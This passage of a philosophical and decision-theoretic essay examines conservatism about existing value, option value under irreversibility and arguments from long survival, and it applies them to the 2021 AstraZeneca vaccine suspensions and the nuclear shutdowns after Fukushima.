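Nebel accepts that Cohen's view supports status quo bias, but he defines the term as a disposition to prefer something because it is the status quo. This definition leaves open whether the preference is rational. If a bias is unjustified by definition, then Nebel is claiming that some of these preferences are not biases.

He doesn't think existence alone counts in favor of anything. To show this, he imagines a genie who offers to switch British traffic to the right-hand side of the road at no cost, with new signs in place and every driver already used to them. Many people would say that Parliament has no reason to prefer the left merely because people drive there now. But the fact that a change would destroy something valuable can count against it, and this reason applies only if the valuable thing already exists.

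Critics of enhancement can therefore answer the reversal test by saying that raising or lowering human intelligence would damage existing ways of life. Nebel considers this only a partial defense, because the benefits of greater intelligence may outweigh the damage.

The essay *Against Conservatism About Value* objects that Cohen has turned a known bias into a principle. The mug experiment gives this some support, because students were reluctant to give up mugs they had just received. If people come to prefer what they have this easily, they would probably want to keep an old college whether or not they had a good reason. But Job's regret hardly seems like the same kind of mistake, since most people would still endorse the regret after learning about the mugs.

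Cohen's principle also creates a problem after a replacement, because the new college then has particular value too. Bader argues that people might therefore have to lament the replacement beforehand and be glad of it, or at least neutral, afterwards. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, supposes that All Souls admits undergraduates, hosts kindergarten birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock label. If someone could reverse these changes the next day, Cohen would surely be in favor. Yet his principle gives a reason to keep the college as it now is, provided it still has some value of its own, and no reason to restore what it was. The principle also implies that you have a reason to keep a pleasant sensation rather than exchange it for a slightly better one, which seems wrong.

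These cases suggest that the reason to keep something comes from a feature that often accompanies existence, rather than from existence itself. Pugh and colleagues think this feature is largely history. They imagine that Michelangelo could have made an even more beautiful statue, of Eve, but only by destroying his *David* for the material. Many people would want to keep *David*. Now suppose he has just finished *Eve* and thinks of a better use for the stone. Destroying *Eve* seems much less objectionable, although it exists just as *David* does. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, likewise argues that historical significance can explain many of Cohen's cases. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, traces the reason to the pain of losing things people have become attached to.

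If Sass or Quigley is right, an ordinary comparison of consequences can include the reason to keep things, because lost history and broken attachments count against change. We can then ask anyone who appeals to them what history would be lost and who is attached to it. Both questions have good answers for a college but are harder to answer for an average IQ of 100.

### Diseases and other bad things

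Cohen's principle protects only valuable things. Smallpox was not valuable, so its long history gave Franklin no reason to leave his son exposed to it. If anything, the principle favors curing diseases, because diseases destroy people who already exist. Pugh and colleagues extend this argument to drugs that would prevent normal ageing, and compare using them to replacing worn stonework on an old building. Cohen also held that justice always overrides the reason to keep existing things, so his view does not defend unjust arrangements against reform.

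His discussion of envy complicates the matter. He wrote that he would not want genetic manipulation to remove all our bad features, partly because they belong to the package that makes human beings the creatures we cherish. Someone could say the same of illness and early death, which have also shaped human life.

Pugh and colleagues reply with the story of Charles, whose pathological envy is straining his marriage. Therapy has failed, so he takes a drug that reduces envy, giving up one existing feature to save another that he values far more. Anyone who defends a bad feature as part of a package has to show that a valuable feature would disappear with it. Someone might be able to show this for envy, but smallpox has been gone since the late 1970s, and human beings are no less valuable without it.

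Disability is a harder case. Nebel notes that a disability may lead a person to projects and relationships they rightly value, and that they may then reasonably prefer their life as it is. That can be a good reason for them to decline treatment, but it does not apply to someone who has not yet built such a life.

Bader asks what Cohen would say about existing things that are bad. If existing good things deserve extra protection, perhaps existing bad things deserve extra hostility. But then it could be right to replace a disease with a slightly worse one just because the first already exists, and then to do the same with the new one. To avoid this, Cohen would have to explain why the bias applies only to good things.

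Pugh and colleagues conclude that Cohen's view supports no sweeping objection to enhancement. It counts most strongly against a radical break with the past, such as a proposal that all future children be girls, an example they take from the philosopher Robert Sparrow. Cohen's reason is therefore strongest for very large changes, where the reversal test is weakest. The test is strongest for a gain of a few IQ points, which would destroy little that Cohen wants to keep.

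Later work has used this view both to defend enhancement and to strengthen objections to it. Danaher (2016), in *An evaluative conservative case for biomedical enhancement*, argues that we may need enhancement to preserve our present values. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu returned to the subject in *Bioconservatism, partiality, and the human nature objection to enhancement* and argue that critics have a stronger objection if they add that people may reasonably be partial to humanity.

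None of this makes inaction the safe option. Bader reports that Cohen thought conservatism sometimes requires people to preserve a thing as well as refrain from destroying it. Cohen's argument defends the existing state, and when the roof of an old college is falling in, the college will be lost unless someone acts.

### The undammed valley

One economic argument for keeping what exists doesn't depend on feeling attached to it. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set it out in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), as did Claude Henry, independently, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974). The argument applies when one choice is irreversible and people expect to learn more.

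Suppose a government can dam a valley now or later. A dam built now is worth 120, and one built later is worth 110 because of the delay. Either dam would destroy the valley permanently. The undammed valley is equally likely to turn out to be worth 200 or 0, and the government will learn which before it has to decide about the later dam.

| Policy | If the valley is worth 200 | If the valley is worth 0 | Expected value |
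|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Never build | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Wait, then decide | 200 (keep the valley) | 110 (build the dam) | 155 |

A planner who compares the dam's value of 120 with the valley's average value of 100 will build, which is a mistake because waiting is worth 155. Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages tend to choose the irreversible option too readily. Arrow and Fisher stressed that this result holds even for a government that doesn't dislike risk, because it can build more later but cannot get the valley back.

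If the government waited and learned nothing, its best choice would be to build the later dam, worth 110. Learning raises the value of waiting to 155. This gain of 45 is the option value, and to get it, the government accepts a dam worth 10 less.

Option value can also justify caution about unlikely dangers. Suppose the chance that the valley is worth 200 is q instead of one half. If the government will never learn more, it should keep the valley only when 200q is greater than 120, so q must be above 60%. If it will learn the answer, it should wait whenever

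200q + 110(1 − q) > 120,

which is true when q is above 1/9, or about 11%. The prospect of learning has lowered the decision threshold from 60% to 11%.

The same arithmetic shows when waiting is a mistake. Suppose the chances are equal again, but the research might not settle what the valley is worth. Waiting is then better than building now only if the chance of an answer is above 10/45, or about 22%. If delay would leave the dam worth less than 40, the government should build now even if it is sure to get an answer. Some questions can also be answered only by trying the thing. A drug's side effects, for example, can't be learned without using it, though a small trial may reveal them at little risk.

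The calculation also depends on the government building the dam if the valley turns out to be worthless. Because of status quo bias, officials who have come to see an undammed valley as normal may find new reasons to leave it alone, and a government that will never build gets only 100 from waiting. Waiting is better than building now only if there is more than a 40/110 chance, or about 36%, that the government would build the dam after learning that the valley is worthless. A temporary ban therefore has option value only if people are willing to lift it.

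### When waiting destroys the option

In the dam example, doing nothing keeps both choices open. Suppose instead that poisoned water from an abandoned mine is seeping towards the valley. A barrier costing 30 would stop it. Without the barrier, the valley will be worthless before anyone can learn whether it would have been worth 200. The dam would be worth the same as before.

Building the barrier keeps the later choice open, so it is worth 155 − 30, or 125. Building the dam now is still worth 120. Doing nothing is worth only 110, because the valley will be lost and the government will be left with the later dam. The argument that favored leaving the valley alone now favors intervening, and doing nothing is the worst of the three policies. The barrier is the best choice as long as it costs less than 35.

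An appeal to irreversibility therefore favors whichever option keeps valuable choices open without sacrificing too much, and that option is not always inaction. If a pesticide might wipe out a species, but the pest it kills might otherwise leave people to starve, supporters and opponents of spraying can both honestly claim to be keeping options open.

### What long survival proves

Another argument for the existing state relies on past experience, whereas option value depends on future learning. Muller (1997) writes in *Conservatism* that, for conservatives, an institution's existence creates a presumption that it has served some useful function. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) make a statistical argument of this kind about ruin in *The Precautionary Principle*.

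One argument for keeping what exists is that small risks accumulate. If an activity carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin each time, the chance of surviving it 1,000 times is about 37%, and the chance of surviving it 5,000 times is below 1%. A process that has run for a very long time is therefore unlikely to carry much risk of ruin at each step. Nature has produced an enormous number of variations over billions of years, and the harm from failures has mostly stayed local. A new technology that spreads around the world has no such record, and its failures might not stay local.

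Taleb and colleagues conclude that when an activity might cause global ruin, its proponents must show with near-certainty that it is safe. Unlike the strong precautionary principle, their rule does not apply to every serious harm. They apply it to genetically modified crops, because they think the harm could spread through the whole environment, but they regard the harm from nuclear energy as more limited and better understood.

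The inference from survival is sound, within limits. Human beings have existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If natural dangers had carried a 1% chance of extinction per century throughout that time, the chance of surviving this long would have been about two in a billion. At 1 in 10,000 per century, it would have been about 82%. The record is strong evidence against the higher figure. A technology in use for ten years has almost no such record. Even if it carried a 1% risk of ruin per century, it would have had a 99.9% chance of getting through its first decade without disaster.

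But something can survive for a long time and still be harmful, as smallpox did. According to an essay published by Liberty Fund (2020), some social practices may persist because they spread well, even if they harm people, as long as they don't destroy the society that adopts them. Long survival shows at most that an arrangement has not been ruinous so far. This is a useful argument against a proposal that might be ruinous, but a weak one against a proposal that could fail without much damage.

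### When evolved arrangements deserve deference

Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg discuss smaller failures in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009). They compare the human body to a complicated machine built by a master engineer, which an amateur is more likely to break than to improve. For any proposed enhancement, they recommend asking why we have not already evolved that way. A good answer is a reason to think the enhancement might work, and the lack of one is a reason for suspicion.

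The answer may be that conditions have changed, as Bostrom and Ord argue for intelligence, or that evolution could not make the improvement. Their example of the second is the appendix, which can become dangerously inflamed. A smaller appendix may be more likely to become inflamed, so evolution could not easily remove it by shrinking it gradually. Its present size may be a local optimum, but a surgeon can remove it entirely.

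Bostrom and Sandberg, like Taleb and colleagues, expect the proponent of a change to justify it, but their standards are very different. For Bostrom and Sandberg, it is enough to explain why evolution fell short, though the treatment must still pass ordinary tests. Taleb and colleagues require near-certainty because they are considering a failure that could reach everyone. That standard would be far too strict for a memory drug that a few volunteers could stop taking, but an engineered organism that nobody could recall would need a stronger justification than Bostrom and Sandberg require.

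Janhonen, in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, suggests that status quo bias may contain some evolved wisdom, and questions Bostrom and Ord's attempt to remove its influence. Bostrom and Sandberg's question applies to this suggestion. A taste for sugar also helped our ancestors, but it serves us badly now that sugar is cheap. Suspicion of anything unfamiliar may have been sensible when people could learn little about a new plant except by eating it, but it is less obviously sensible now that people can run clinical trials.

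### A record made under other conditions

A record of survival is evidence about the future only if the future resembles the past. A village may have drawn water from the same well for 500 years while the water table slowly fell, and the well's record will be perfect until the day it runs dry. Taleb made a similar point in *The Black Swan* (2007) with a turkey whose confidence in the farmer grows with each feeding and is highest just before he kills it.

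This limits what the argument from survival can defend. The biosphere is billions of years old, but industrial society is a few centuries old, and nuclear weapons have existed only since 1945. A state this recent has not passed the tests that Taleb and colleagues have in mind. Leaving things alone may then mean continuing an experiment, and whoever wants to continue it also has a burden of proof.

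Survival can mislead in another way, because only survivors can examine the record. How much this matters depends on what people are uncertain about. Imagine 1,000 planets on which intelligent life has appeared. Half are safe, and the other half are so dangerous that intelligent life survives on only 1% of them. That leaves survivors on 500 safe planets and 5 dangerous ones. Someone who knows only that intelligent life has survived on their planet can be 99% confident that the planet is safe.

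Now suppose that all the planets are equally safe or all are equally dangerous, and nobody knows which. Either way, there will be survivors somewhere, and all of them will find that their planet has survived. Some philosophers conclude that survival therefore provides no evidence about the danger. Others reply that there would be far more survivors if the planets were safe, so being one of them is evidence of safety. Philosophers have not settled the question. If the first group is right, the calculation about humanity's 2,000 centuries is less reassuring than it seems.

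The difficulty arises only for disasters that would have left no survivors. When a college, a crop or a drug fails, plenty of people remain to report it, so we can take the record of such things at face value, provided we count the ones that failed as well as the ones that lasted. Even for disasters that could end humanity, some evidence does not depend on our having survived. For example, craters on the Moon help show how often large asteroids have struck this part of the solar system.

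## The suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine in March 2021

In March 2021, seventeen European Union countries stopped using AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine while regulators investigated reports of blood clots. Since an answer was likely to come soon, waiting had some option value. But the epidemic continued in the meantime, so delaying vaccination also put people at risk from COVID-19.

### From the first reports to Denmark's withdrawal

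By 10 March, regulators had received 30 reports of clotting among nearly 5 million people vaccinated in the European Economic Area. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, noted that clots were no more common among vaccinated people than in the general population. It advised that vaccination could continue during the investigation.

On 11 March, Denmark paused the vaccine for 14 days after one vaccinated person had died there. In *Vaccination with the COVID-19 vaccine from AstraZeneca is put on hold* (2021), the Danish Health Authority cited "a precautionary principle" and acknowledged that it was too early to tell whether the vaccine had caused the clots. Germany continued using the vaccine at first. In *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021), the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, Germany's vaccine regulator, found no evidence that the vaccine had caused the Danish death.

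Four days later the institute changed its advice. Its *Temporary Suspension of Vaccination with COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021) describes "a striking accumulation" of very rare clots in the veins of the brain, together with a shortage of platelets, the blood cells that help wounds close. SABC News reported seven German cases of clots in these veins, three of them fatal. This pattern had not been visible in the overall number of clots, because ordinary clots are common. Germany, France and Italy suspended the vaccine on 15 March, according to Reuters' *Germany, Italy, France suspend AstraZeneca vaccine amid safety fears*. Spain had joined them by the next day.

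The European Medicines Agency (EMA) gave its preliminary conclusions on 18 March. About 20 million people in the UK and the European Economic Area had received the vaccine, and the EMA's *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021) reports 18 cases of clots in the veins that drain the brain and 7 of clots in many blood vessels at once. Almost all the cases the EMA had examined were in women under 55. It considered a causal link possible but unproven, and judged that the vaccine's benefits still outweighed its risks. The next day Italy resumed vaccination, and the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut (2021) recommended that Germany do the same, although the institute had received about one report of the syndrome per 100,000 vaccinations, more than it would have expected by chance.

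On 7 April the EMA announced that it had found a possible link. According to the European Medicines Agency's *AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine*, it had reviewed 86 cases, 18 of them fatal, among about 25 million people who had received the vaccine. That is about one case in 290,000, well below the German figure, perhaps because some countries reported cases more thoroughly than others. Several countries, including Germany, restricted the vaccine to older people.

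On 14 April Denmark became the first EU country to drop the vaccine from its programme (Buttler and Wienberg, 2021, *Denmark Becomes First in EU to Drop AstraZeneca Vaccine*). About 150,000 people there had received at least one dose, according to UNB. The Danish Health Authority accepted the EMA's view that the benefits outweighed the risks in general (*Denmark continues its vaccine rollout without the COVID-19 vaccine from AstraZeneca*). But Denmark had its epidemic under control and had other vaccines, and most of the people still waiting to be vaccinated were young enough to be at low risk from COVID-19.

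### The risks by age

Later in April the EMA put the risk of the clotting syndrome at about 1 in 100,000 vaccinated people. Its analysis, also headed *AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine*, uses three monthly infection rates per 100,000 people: low (55, the European rate in September 2020), medium (401, the rate in March 2021) and high (886, the rate in January 2021). The vaccine did more good where infections were more common and in older people.

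A chart in The Guardian's *How the rate of ICU admissions prevented by having the AstraZeneca vaccine* (2021) gives figures by age for a fairly low infection rate, roughly that of the UK in March. The last two columns of this table extend these figures to higher infection rates, on the assumption that prevented intensive-care admissions rise in proportion to infections. A tenfold difference is realistic, since the EMA's high rate was sixteen times its low one. All figures are per 100,000 people.

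| Age | Serious harms from the vaccine | Intensive-care admissions prevented, low rate | At three times that rate | At ten times that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 8 |
| 30–39 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.1 | 27 |
| 40–49 | 0.5 | 5.7 | 17.1 | 57 |
| 50–59 | 0.4 | 10.5 | 31.5 | 105 |
| 60–69 | 0.2 | 14.1 | 42.3 | 141 |

At the low rate, the vaccine did slightly more harm than good to people in their twenties, if a serious harm from it is as bad as an admission to intensive care. For people in their sixties, it prevented about 70 admissions for every serious harm it caused.

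These figures compare having the vaccine with not having it, whereas a pause only delays it. The European Medicines Agency's *Annex to Vaxzevria Art.5.3* (2021) counts the vaccine's benefits over four months. If the benefits in the table also cover four months and build up evenly, a week's delay for people in their sixties means about 0.8 more admissions per 100,000, four times the number of serious harms from vaccinating all 100,000. Continuing was better for this group, and confirming the link to the clots would not have changed that unless the danger had turned out to be about 70 times the later estimate.

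A pause was easier to defend for people in their twenties. At the low rate, a week's delay would have led to only about 0.046 extra admissions per 100,000 (C). If the vaccine did cause the clots, withholding it would have prevented a net 0.3 cases of serious illness (H). These values give a decision threshold of about 13%, so a pause was worthwhile if a link was at least that likely and a week was enough to settle the question. By 15 March, with the German cases known, it was reasonable to think a link was that likely.

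Denmark's withdrawal is also defensible on these figures. Suppose a 25-year-old would have to wait six weeks for another vaccine that does not cause clots. At the low rate, waiting leads to about 0.3 more admissions per 100,000 and avoids 1.1 serious harms. At ten times that rate, it leads to 2.8 more admissions, so waiting is worse. For somebody in their sixties, waiting is worse even at the low rate, because it leads to about 5 more admissions and avoids only 0.2 serious harms. The director of the Danish Health Authority, Søren Brostrøm, said he would not hesitate to use the vaccine if Denmark were in the middle of a violent third outbreak.

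All of these figures are approximate. Both the European Medicines Agency's analysis and the calculations above leave out an individual's own risk, which depends on factors such as occupation and other illnesses. The agency relied on voluntary reports from doctors and patients, and did not have enough data to analyse women and men separately. The calculations also omit the people an unvaccinated 25-year-old might infect, who may be much older. Including them would strengthen the case for vaccinating young people.

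### A model of the interruption

Faranda, Alberti and colleagues (2021), in *Interrupting vaccination policies can greatly spread SARS-CoV-2 and enhance mortality from COVID-19*, do count infections passed on to others. They modelled the epidemics in Italy and France from 15 March, dividing each population into people who were susceptible, exposed, infectious or recovered. In the basic scenario, each country vaccinated 100,000 people a day with a vaccine that was 59% effective. They ran each scenario 1,000 times with random variation and counted the extra COVID-19 deaths that a temporary stop in vaccination caused over 500 days.

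| Scenario | Deaths, Italy | Deaths, France |
|---|---|---|
| 3-day pause | 260 ± 50 | 130 ± 20 |
| 7-day pause | 790 ± 90 | 160 ± 30 |
| 14-day pause | 1,700 ± 500 | 430 ± 70 |
| No vaccination for 500 days | 9,000 ± 3,000 | 1,200 ± 400 |
| Clots over 500 days of vaccination, if all are fatal | about 280 | about 300 |
| Clots over 500 days of vaccination, if 30% are fatal | about 90 | about 100 |

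Italy's figures are higher mainly because each infected person there was infecting more people. Vaccinating at double speed after the pause, for as many days as it had lasted, prevented only about half of the extra deaths, because people infected during the pause had already infected others.

Faranda and colleagues conclude that interrupting vaccination causes far more deaths than the clots would, even in the worst case. Their figures for France do not quite support this, because they show fewer deaths from a pause of a week or less than from clots in the worst case. However, the clot figure covers 500 days of vaccination, which makes the comparison too favorable to the pause. A week's vaccinations would cause about four deaths even if every clot were fatal, and most of those deaths would still occur once vaccination resumed, unless the pause led to safer use.

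The clot estimate has held up fairly well. It assumed 6 cases per million vaccinations, and the EMA's later figure was about 10 per million. At that rate, if a fifth of cases were fatal, as in the EMA's April review, 50 million vaccinations would lead to about 100 deaths, close to the 30% scenario.

The estimate of COVID-19 deaths is less reliable. The model has only one vaccine, so suspending it stops all vaccination, whereas Italy and France were also using others. It applies the same death rate to people of every age, 1.5% per day of infection, which comes to about 4% in total because infections in the model last nearly three days on average. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, a week's pause would still cause about 80 deaths in Italy and 16 in France, compared with at most four from clots. Faranda and colleagues describe their results as order-of-magnitude estimates, and they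 did not include the further harm if a suspension put people off the vaccine.

### Whether people still wanted the vaccine

The best evidence on that harm is from Italy, which suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine for four days but kept giving people the Pfizer one. *Perceived risk and vaccine hesitancy* (Deiana, Geraci and colleagues, 2022) compared the two. Daily vaccinations with each had followed similar trends until the authorities withdrew a batch of the AstraZeneca vaccine on 11 March. The researchers' VoxEU summary, which has the same title, reports that after the suspension ended, people received about 63 fewer AstraZeneca doses a day per 100,000 inhabitants than expected from the earlier pattern, a fall of 55%. Two weeks later the shortfall was 58%.

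News of clots before the suspension had no measurable effect on uptake, which suggests that people reacted more to the authorities' decision than to the reports. The suspension's effect was smaller in regions with more COVID-19 and larger where more people searched the internet for "thrombosis".

Some people switched from AstraZeneca to Pfizer, so the fall in AstraZeneca vaccinations was larger than any fall in vaccinations overall. Because switching also raised the number of Pfizer vaccinations, a comparison that uses Pfizer as its baseline will exaggerate how many people the suspension deterred.

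*Information and vaccine hesitancy* (Agosti, Toffolutti and colleagues, 2022) analysed survey answers about COVID-19 vaccines in general from 35,390 unvaccinated people in 28 countries. After the suspensions, the share who said they were unlikely to get vaccinated rose by 5 to 7.5 percentage points more in the 17 countries that had suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine than in the other 11. The survey recruited people through Facebook, so its sample was not representative, and it recorded intentions rather than vaccinations.

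Carrieri, Guthmuller and Wübker (2023), in *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy*, compared survey answers week by week and found that hesitancy rose by 4 percentage points just after the suspensions, though most of the rise soon disappeared. It was concentrated among people with little trust in science, while those with high trust hardly reacted. They also describe a study of eight Western countries in which some of the extra hesitancy was a response to bans abroad. If so, the suspensions also affected the 11 countries that kept using the vaccine, and the comparison by Agosti and colleagues may understate the effect.

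Not every study found an effect. Agosti and colleagues mention research that followed people in Denmark over time and found no sign that the clotting reports had made them less willing to get vaccinated.

### Neglect or prudence

Suspending a vaccine is an act, since the campaign would have continued if officials had done nothing, so a simple reluctance to act cannot explain the suspensions. Omission bias can explain them only if officials saw each injection as an act and each missed injection as an omission, much as the participants in the vaccination experiments did.

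The first Danish announcement partly fits this explanation. It says it is "unacceptable that any preventative treatment, such as vaccinations, should cause severe side effects" and promises a prompt reaction to "the slightest indication" of a risk. Taken literally, this is the strong precautionary principle with a threshold of zero, which would rule out almost any vaccine.

But the Danish authority also considered the harm from waiting. In its announcement, it said that Denmark needed every dose it could get, gave a worst-case timetable without the AstraZeneca vaccine, and reserved the other two vaccines for the almost one million people aged 65 to 84 who were still waiting. Brostrøm judged that enough frontline workers already had protection to keep hospitals and elderly care running. The authority may still have given too little weight to the harm from waiting.

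The risk of being blamed for deaths gave officials another reason to suspend the vaccine. Faranda and colleagues note that Italian investigators were considering manslaughter charges against health workers after people they had vaccinated died of clots. A death from COVID-19 would have been much harder to connect to a cancelled vaccination appointment.

The first argument that the pauses were prudent is that the danger was real. The EMA's later findings support the German regulator's suspicion, but not Denmark's decision four days earlier, when the evidence was much weaker. The pauses in Germany and Italy were also short, and the investigation led to safer use of the vaccine, mainly in older people.

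Regulators could investigate while vaccination continued, as the EMA had recommended from the start. The UK kept using the vaccine, and its reports helped reveal the danger. The Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's advice to see a doctor about a persistent headache would have been just as useful without a pause. The pause added only that people were spared an injection until the risk was clearer, which was valuable only for those who might then have been better off without it.

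That is why suspending the vaccine for everyone is hard to justify. Officials did not yet know which groups were most at risk from the clots, and the European Medicines Agency's *AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine*, published after the agency's March statement, still says that the review had not identified age as a risk factor. But officials knew that COVID-19 was far more dangerous to older people and that the reported clots were extremely rare. That justified offering the vaccine to people over 60 while pausing it for younger people, at least where older people could not immediately get another vaccine.

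Officials also wanted to protect public trust. The Danish authority said it was acting immediately partly so that people would have confidence in the vaccines, but there is little evidence that the suspensions had this effect. In Italy, uptake fell after the authorities declared the vaccine safe to use again. Agosti and colleagues report that trust in governments, health systems and drug companies had been falling before the suspensions, and then levelled off or rose slightly. This could mean that people approved of the caution, but the same article also says that trust in governments and drug companies fell faster afterwards.

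Nobody can know what would have happened if governments had kept using the vaccine and then had to admit that it could kill. People might have concluded that officials had hidden the danger, and refused other vaccines too. That possibility could justify a pause that leads to a few more deaths in the short term, but it is a guess. Studies that compared people's behaviour or intentions before and after the suspensions mostly found more reluctance afterwards. Some of that reluctance was reasonable, since a young Italian who waited for the Pfizer vaccine was avoiding a real risk. But a 65-year-old who did the same was probably making a mistake, and the suspension had made that mistake more likely.

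## Nuclear plants closed after the Fukushima accident

Most of the nuclear reactors that Japan and Germany shut down after the Fukushima accident in March 2011 never reopened, whereas Italy resumed using the AstraZeneca vaccine after four days. The closures lasted long enough for researchers to estimate the resulting deaths, and for a closed plant to become the status quo.

### Two shutdowns

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake off north-eastern Japan sent a tsunami 13 to 15 metres high into the Fukushima Daiichi power plant. The water cut power to the reactors' cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. About 160,000 people fled, and fifteen years later some areas are still unlivable, according to Yamaguchi (2026) in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*.

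The government ordered reactors in areas with a high earthquake risk to shut down urgently, and the others stopped over the following months. By May 2012 none of Japan's 54 reactors was running. Nuclear power had supplied about 30% of the country's electricity (He and Tanaka 2023, *Energy Saving May Kill*). Power companies went back to old fossil fuel plants, but the country was still short of power, so the government asked some regions to cut their summer electricity use by as much as 15%.

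Many of the later closures required no shutdown order. Japanese reactors have to stop for inspection roughly once a year, and after the accident, those that had stopped did not get permission to restart. The status quo was a running reactor, but by default it would be idle within about a year.

Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors in 2011 and planned to close the rest by 2022. The last three ran until April 2023. Nuclear power had supplied a little over a fifth of German electricity, and coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost output. The decision partly returned to earlier policy, because a 2002 law had already set the reactors to close and the government had extended their lives only in late 2010.

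### Cold homes and hot summers in Japan

In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) studied how the Japanese closures affected electricity prices. Prices rose because fossil fuels cost more than running the reactors. Households then used less electricity, and more people died in very cold weather. The researchers could treat the price rises as a kind of natural experiment because the shutdown caused them, not any change in the households. They estimated that the higher prices had caused more deaths than the accident.

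He and Tanaka adjust the later, published estimate for population to get about 1,100 deaths a year. One uncertain step in the estimate is how strongly people respond to prices. The published study's estimates imply that a 10% price rise cuts winter electricity use by 1.2% to 2.5%. In summer, the estimated effect ranges from a 1.8% cut to a slight increase, and the study found no rise in deaths from heat.

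Closing other nuclear plants could only prevent a future accident, so the deaths from closure have to be compared with the deaths from such an accident multiplied by its probability. Comparing them with the deaths from the Fukushima accident does not settle whether a government should close its plants.

He and Tanaka studied the energy-saving campaigns instead of prices. The government set each region an energy-saving target that depended mainly on how much nuclear power it had lost. The target averaged 10% in Kansai, the region around Osaka, which had generated 51% of its electricity from nuclear power, and 3.4% in Chubu, which had generated about 9%. They used monthly deaths from 2008 to 2015 in 44 of Japan's 47 prefectures to test whether an extra day of extreme heat or cold killed more people where the target was higher.

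The electricity-saving targets increased deaths, especially in hot weather. At the average target of 8.2%, each additional day with a mean temperature above 30°C led to about 0.15 more deaths per 100,000 people than it would have without a target (95% confidence interval about 0.04 to 0.26, calculated from the standard error). Before the accident, hot days had not become deadlier in the regions that later received high targets. When the researchers randomly shuffled the targets 1,000 times, the effect of hot days was rarely as large as in the real data.

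Some evidence also supports the steps between the campaign and the deaths. The government told people to set their air conditioners no lower than 28°C and to use fans where possible. In the Tokyo and Tohoku areas, the average setting rose from 24.1°C to 26.4°C in the first summer. On the hottest days, the campaigns increased ambulance calls for heatstroke by about half. Younger adults mostly recovered, and the extra deaths were among people over 65.

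He and Tanaka estimate that the campaigns led to about 7,710 early deaths a year, or 0.7% of all deaths in Japan. This estimate is much less certain than the finding that hot days became deadlier, because it assumes the effect was the same everywhere and in every year. For people over 65, the standard errors imply a margin of about a quarter in either direction for moderately hot days and about a half for the hottest ones. Around 40% of the estimated deaths also fell outside the summer, when people cut their electricity use less.

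The two Japanese estimates overlap, so they should not be added together. Price rises explain only 10 to 30% of the fall in summer electricity use, according to He and Tanaka, which may be why the price study found no summer deaths. Not all of the 7,710 deaths were an unavoidable result of closing reactors. The earthquake had also knocked out other power stations, and the government could have asked offices to save more while telling older people to keep their air conditioning on.

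### Coal smoke in Germany

In Germany, the closures caused deaths mainly through air pollution. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly records from power plants to estimate how much electricity each would have produced if the closed reactors had kept running. They compared these estimates with actual production to identify which plants had replaced the reactors' output. These were mainly coal plants, whose smoke causes heart and lung disease.

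The 2019 working paper put the cost of the closures at about $12 billion a year. Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* reports that air pollution accounted for $8.7 billion of this, or about $8 million per death. The published version, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, 2022), lowered the total to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from pollution deaths. The change shows how sensitive such estimates are to the method. It does not necessarily mean that the estimated number of deaths fell, because the cost also depends on the value given to each life.

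He and Tanaka tested for the same effect in Japan and found no significant increase in pollution where the targets were higher. They suggest that Japan's fossil-fuel plants may be too far from the big cities, or too clean, for the effect to show up. Germany's death toll therefore cannot simply be scaled to estimate Japan's, or vice versa.

### How likely an accident would have to be

To apply the decision threshold C / (C + H) to these estimates, let C be the number of people who die each year because the plants are closed, and A the number who would die in a severe accident. The C deaths occur whether or not there would have been an accident, so closure saves A − C lives when it prevents one. Substituting A − C for H reduces the threshold to C / A. Closure saves lives only if the yearly probability of an accident is higher than C / A.

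| Deaths a year from closure | Threshold if an accident kills 1,000 | If it kills 10,000 | If it kills 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 550 (half the German estimate) | 55% | 5.5% | 0.55% |
| 1,100 (Germany, or Japanese prices) | Closure never saves lives | 11% | 1.1% |
| 7,710 (Japanese energy saving) | Closure never saves lives | 77% | 7.7% |

Past accidents give a rough estimate of the probability. By 2011 the world's commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years, and two accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima, had reached the highest level on the international scale. At that rate, ten reactors would have such an accident about once in 750 years. If closing ten German reactors causes 1,100 deaths a year, it saves lives overall only if such an accident would kill more than 825,000 people. Most estimates of Chernobyl's eventual death toll are in the thousands or tens of thousands.

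Two accidents are too few to estimate the accident rate precisely. The true rate could well be three times as high, but even then an accident would have to kill about 275,000 people for the closures to prevent as many deaths as they caused. Halving the estimate of deaths from pollution as well would reduce this to about 140,000. On deaths alone, the German decision is very hard to defend.

Japan had more reason to worry, having had one severe accident in about 45 years of nuclear power. If the chance of another was one in 45 each year and closure caused 1,100 deaths a year, the next accident would have to kill about 50,000 people for closure to save lives overall. At 7,710 deaths a year from closure, it would have to kill about 350,000. A rate calculated just after an accident is also likely to be too high, for the same reason people overestimate the risk of earthquakes just after one.

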